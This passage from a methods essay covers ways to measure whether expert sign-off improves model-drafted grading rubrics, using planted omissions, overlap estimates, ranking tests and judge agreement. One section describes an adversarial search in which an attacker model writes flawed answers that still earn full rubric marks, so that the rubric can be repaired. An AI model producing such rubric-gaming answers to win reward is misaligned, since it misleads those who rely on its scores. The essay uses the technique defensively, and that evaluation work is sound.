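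The main drawback is the time and money this takes. Shah and colleagues report that their clinicians spent about 18 minutes on each accepted rubric, or roughly $30 at $100 an hour. At that rate, 200 rubrics would take 60 hours and cost $6,000, plus the panel's time. Those rubrics typically had only five criteria, and longer ones would cost more. The PPT-EVAL annotators needed 75 minutes per rubric even with a draft, so 200 rubrics would take them 250 hours.

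A hundred tasks should be enough to detect differences like those in the table. If recall has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across rubrics, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 5.5 points. Some teams could run the test with little extra work. Shah and colleagues already let clinicians start from either an empty or a pre-filled rubric, so they would only have needed to assign the starting point at random.

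The panel can't count a requirement that nobody proposed, so all three recall figures would probably be too high. Experts may also be more careful than usual if they know they are in an experiment.

### Removing good criteria to see whether experts restore them

Contractors planted bugs in code to test CriticGPT, and a team can test its experts in much the same way by removing criteria from drafts. Before the expert sees a draft, someone removes one or two criteria that other experts have already agreed the task needs. The expert reviews the draft as usual. Someone else then checks whether the finished rubric covers the removed points in any wording, and restores any that are still missing before the rubric is used.

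If experts restore 30 of 120 removed criteria, their add rate is 25%. The standard error is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 / 120, or about 4 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 33%. In the earlier 20-criterion example, the expert needed an add rate above 20% to do better than she would have alone. The interval includes 20%, so 120 removals are too few to show whether the experts' add rate is above that threshold. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many removals, or 480.

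The calculation treats the 120 removals as independent, which they may not be. If ten experts each review 12 of these drafts and two of them make nearly all the restorations, the team has learned more about those two than about experts in general. It should report each expert's rate as well as the average.

This test takes little extra work, because the experts would be reviewing drafts anyway. Most of that work is confirming that each removed criterion is needed and deciding what counts as restoring it. Suppose the removed criterion is that the answer asks about a blow to the head, and the expert adds one about asking whether the person has any other injuries. The team could reasonably count this or not, but it should choose a rule before looking at the results.

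The biggest weakness is that the model thought of all the removed criteria, so they are probably more obvious than the ones it missed. A doctor is more likely to notice that a rubric about warfarin no longer suggests paracetamol than to think of numbness or trouble urinating, so the measured add rate may be too high.

A team can correct for this by including omissions from real failures. If a bad answer or a complaint reveals that a signed-off draft lacked an important criterion, the team can give the original draft to a new expert and see whether she catches the omission. It should report the catch rate for these omissions separately, since it is likely to be lower.

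Experts who know about the removals might search harder than usual, which would spoil a one-off test. A team could instead keep running the test permanently and tell every reviewer that some drafts have criteria missing on purpose. Any extra effort would then be part of the experts' normal work, which the test would measure.

### Having the expert write her own list first

If an expert lists her criteria before opening the draft, the team can use the overlap between her list and the draft's to estimate how many criteria the task needs. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

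Let n₁ be the number of valid criteria on the expert's list, n₂ the number in the draft and N the unknown total. If the lists are independent, the draft should include about the same share of the expert's criteria as it does of all the needed ones:

overlap / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N

Rearranging gives

N ≈ n₁n₂ / overlap

In the 20-criterion example, the expert lists 12 needed criteria, the draft has 10, and 7 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 7, or about 17. Together the lists contain 15 different criteria, so the team would conclude that about two are still missing, when in fact five are.

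The estimate is too low because the lists aren't independent. Some criteria are obvious to both the expert and the model, and others are hard for both to think of. Independent lists would be expected to share 12 × 10 / 20 = 6 criteria, and the formula would then give the correct total of 20. With just one more shared criterion, the formula misses three of the five omissions.

Chance can also change the estimate substantially; with an overlap of 5, it would be 24. A team should therefore combine results from many tasks and treat the estimate as a likely minimum. It also needs to remove invalid criteria before counting. If the draft's ten invalid criteria stayed in, n₂ would be 20 and the estimate would double to 34.

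Writing first has another benefit that doesn't depend on the formula. The expert's list includes five needed criteria that the draft lacks, and the team can see how many of them reach the finished rubric. If she drops three after reading the draft, someone can ask her why. She may have had a good reason, or she may have assumed the model would have included anything important.

But writing a full list takes about as long as writing a rubric from scratch, which uses up most of the time that having a model draft the rubric was supposed to save. It might be sensible to do it for only a random tenth of tasks. Adding a list from an expert in a different specialty would help expose blind spots that the model and the first expert share.

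### Checking how the rubric ranks answers

In the ranking test that Shah and colleagues used, a rubric passes if it scores the note a clinician judged best above the one judged worst. The test doesn't need a list of missing criteria. A team could measure the effect of sign-off by running it on each draft and again on the signed-off version. If 50 of 100 drafts pass and 70 of the signed-off versions do, the experts' edits have brought the scores closer to expert judgment.

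Ideally, different people would choose the notes and edit the rubric. In Shah and colleagues' project, the same clinician did both, and so knew which difference the rubric had to capture. In the final set of 1,646 rubrics, the best note typically beat the worst by 83 percentage points, but every one of those rubrics had already passed the test. The researchers didn't run the test on the rubrics written by o3, so there is no pass rate for model-written rubrics to compare with the clinicians'.

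The scoring is automatic and cheap, and an expert needs only a few minutes to read three to five notes. However, a rubric can pass while leaving out a lot. The clinicians' rubrics had as few as one criterion, which is enough to pass if it captures the difference between the two notes.

Two good answers that differ in one important respect make a harder and more useful test. But some differences aren't worth testing. One of the clinicians struggled to separate similar notes and described this as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference."

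Perfect scores are also worth checking. For the last three versions of the note-writing system, at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. The notes with those scores may have been excellent, or may have had faults the rubrics didn't cover. An expert can find out which by reading a sample of them.

### Searching for bad answers that get full marks

A team can deliberately produce bad answers that get a perfect score, instead of waiting for one to turn up. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such answers so that they could repair a rubric before using it in training. This model, which they call the attacker, sees the task and the rubric and tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but still fails the person who asked.

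A second model grades the answer. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model agrees that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without a change.

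An attacker could write an answer that meets all six criteria in the warfarin draft but also says a knock on the head needs no medical attention unless you passed out. The answer would score 20/20, even though following that advice could kill someone.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. They also tried two weaker versions of the method.

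| Method | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Initial draft, no repairs | 70.1% |
| Model describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| Model writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| Full method | 77.1% |

Producing a bad answer that still scored well helped much more than describing what might go wrong. It seems plausible that the same is true of people, but we don't know. An expert might find more omissions by reading a terrible answer with a perfect score than by thinking about what the rubric lacks. The PPT-EVAL annotators did something similar when they checked how their rubrics would score half-finished slides.

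The repairs also helped in training. Before training, a small model averaged 28.9 on difficult medical questions with criteria written by physicians. Training with the unrepaired drafts raised its average to 29.6, while training with the repaired ones instead raised it to 32.2. The repairs didn't use the physicians' criteria, so the repair process had apparently found things that doctors care about.

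A team could run the same search on each draft and its signed-off version, with an expert confirming each fault. If the search finds a serious fault in 40 of 100 drafts and 35 of the signed-off versions, the reviewers have fixed few of the faults. Confirming the faults shouldn't take long, because the expert only has to read answers that got full marks. The search needs many model calls, but Yang and colleagues found that the cost levelled off after about three rounds, because more than half of the rubrics had stopped changing.

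A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the rubric is complete. In the original method, one model plays every role except grading. If it hasn't learned that a minor blow to the head is dangerous for someone on warfarin, it is unlikely to write an answer that exploits a rubric that omits this risk, or to flag the danger if it does. Yang and colleagues also warn that the quality judge's mistakes can end up in the revised rubric. Using several models as attackers would probably help, since Siro and colleagues found that models can differ widely in how they apply the same criteria.

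The average number of criteria barely changed during the repairs, rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests, so many of the repairs must have made existing criteria more specific. Experts can also fill gaps by rewording criteria, and a team that measures sign-off by counting only added criteria would miss those changes.

### Why agreement among judge models is a poor test

A team can check whether several judge models give more similar scores after the expert's edits. This is cheap and needs no further human input, but judges can agree with each other more without agreeing with people more. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found this on one of three datasets. On the other two, they found no clear improvement in either kind of agreement.

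One study used five judge models from three companies to score news summaries, medical conversations and general chat. It split each rubric into separate clauses and identified those on which the judges disagreed most. An editing model then rewrote these clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human scores. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

| Change from the original rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
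|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| General chat | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Agreement among judges is measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets. Only the increase among judges on news summaries, from 0.577 to 0.646, met the standard the researchers had set in advance. Rewriting the control clauses produced almost none of that increase, so the judges' disagreements had correctly identified wording they read differently.

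This is probably because an unclear clause has several possible meanings. The editing model can pick one and state it clearly, and the judges will then apply it consistently. But they will be consistently wrong if the people who scored the summaries had a different meaning in mind.

This evidence has limits. The study tested only whether it could detect a change in agreement with people, which can't establish that agreement stayed the same. The interval for news summaries runs from −0.037 to +0.021. For the medical conversations, the edits affected only 15% of the items. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which might have made the edits easier for those judges to follow.

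Still, Han and Kim sensibly suggest using the judges' disagreements to find where a rubric is unclear, then having people decide what it should mean. An expert can contribute something here that a model can't work out from the wording alone. A team could test her contribution by having other experts score some answers without a rubric, then checking whether her edits move the judges' scores closer to those experts' scores.

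### Other ways to divide the work

If reviewing a draft makes experts less likely to notice omissions, a team can have the expert write the rubric and a model check it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* used this method for 120 questions about business documents, each with about 45 criteria. A model flagged possible faults, an expert decided what to do about each one, and an independent reviewer ran the check again. Rubrics typically needed two or three rounds.

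In one case, the check flagged a criterion that said only that downloads should be blocked, and the expert changed it to specify sensitive documents on devices that don't meet security rules. The checks covered eight kinds of fault, including duplicates, vague wording and criteria that repeat the question, but not missing criteria. A team could add a step in which a model suggests missing criteria after the expert has finished. The number of suggestions the expert accepts would measure what the model adds to the expert's work, rather than what the expert adds to the model's.

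For some questions, the benchmark's developers also had experts from one organisation write the reference answers and experts from another write the rubrics, so that the rubric writers wouldn't simply follow the first group's view of the task. An expert can become anchored to a colleague's answer as well as to a model's draft.

Another option is for experts to comment on answers and for a model to turn the comments into criteria. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a model infer a rubric from comments on particular passages. The model then used the rubric to predict the comments on those passages, and revised it where the predictions differed from the original comments. On research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including a new one that required literature reviews to compare and criticise papers instead of listing them.

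In six other subjects, the researchers had a model compare the inferred rubrics with existing reference rubrics. On a 10-point scale, revision raised recall by 1.17 points on average and lowered precision by 0.19. About four-fifths of the gain in recall came from two of the six subjects. The researchers had also generated the comments in these subjects from the reference rubrics, so the test mainly shows that a model can recover criteria that the comments already reflect. Real experts' comments may cover the criteria less completely.

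This approach avoids showing the expert a draft rubric, and many specialists probably find it more natural to criticise an answer than to write criteria. But every comment in Yoshida and colleagues' method is attached to a particular passage. A doctor who notices that an answer never asks about a head injury has no obvious passage to highlight. A team using this method should give experts a separate place to say what the answer leaves out.

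Tkachenko and colleagues take the opposite approach in Rubricon, where models fill as many gaps as they can before an expert sees the rubric. The system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. The researchers measured how closely the resulting rankings of eight answers matched those from expert-written rubrics, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

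| Stage | Average match with expert rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After borrowing from the other drafts and rechecking the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| After writing test answers and looking for what the rubric missed | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round raised the match to 0.428. As in the *Rubric Armor* experiments, writing whole answers helped more than rereading the task and the list. The match is still far from perfect, which fits the researchers' advice that experts should always review the result.

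Filling the easy gaps first probably leaves the expert with omissions that are harder to spot, so her add rate may fall even if she is just as careful as before. A team that switches to a method like this shouldn't compare the new rate directly with the old one.

The expert should also see the criteria that Rubricon removed. It drops a criterion if the weaker model's answers meet it over 10 percentage points more often than the stronger model's. This usually makes sense, but if the stronger model tends to ramble, the rule could remove a good criterion about brevity before anyone reads it.

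### What a dataset should report

A team that describes its dataset's rubrics as expert-reviewed should report what the experts saw and what they changed. The figures below are an invented example for a set of 200 rubrics.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| What the expert saw first | The task and the draft, but no answers |
| Criteria in the drafts | 2,000 |
| Criteria deleted | 240 |
| Criteria reworded or given a new weight | 300 |
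| Criteria added | 60, in 35 rubrics |
| Additions by each of the five experts | 0, 2, 5, 12 and 41 |
| Median review time | 9 minutes |
| Removed criteria that experts restored | 30 of 120 |

The team should count only new requirements as additions, because splitting one criterion into two makes a rubric longer without making it more complete. For the same reason, it should separate edits that change what an answer has to do from edits that only tidy the wording. In this example, one expert made 41 of the 60 additions, so the average of 0.3 per rubric is a poor guide to a typical review.

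Review time is most useful when compared with the length of the draft. Nine minutes for ten criteria allows less than a minute each, including the time to read the task and think about what is missing. A short review time limits how much searching the expert could have done, though it doesn't prove that the review was careless.

What the expert saw first is the easiest of these to record, and it affects how to interpret the others. An expert who wrote her own list before opening the draft may add ten criteria in a few minutes by copying them across, while one who started with the draft may read carefully for half an hour and add none. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* already gives this sort of detail by identifying which groups of rubrics came from the reference answers and which ones experts wrote independently. Publishing each draft next to its signed-off version would let outsiders count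 the changes themselves.
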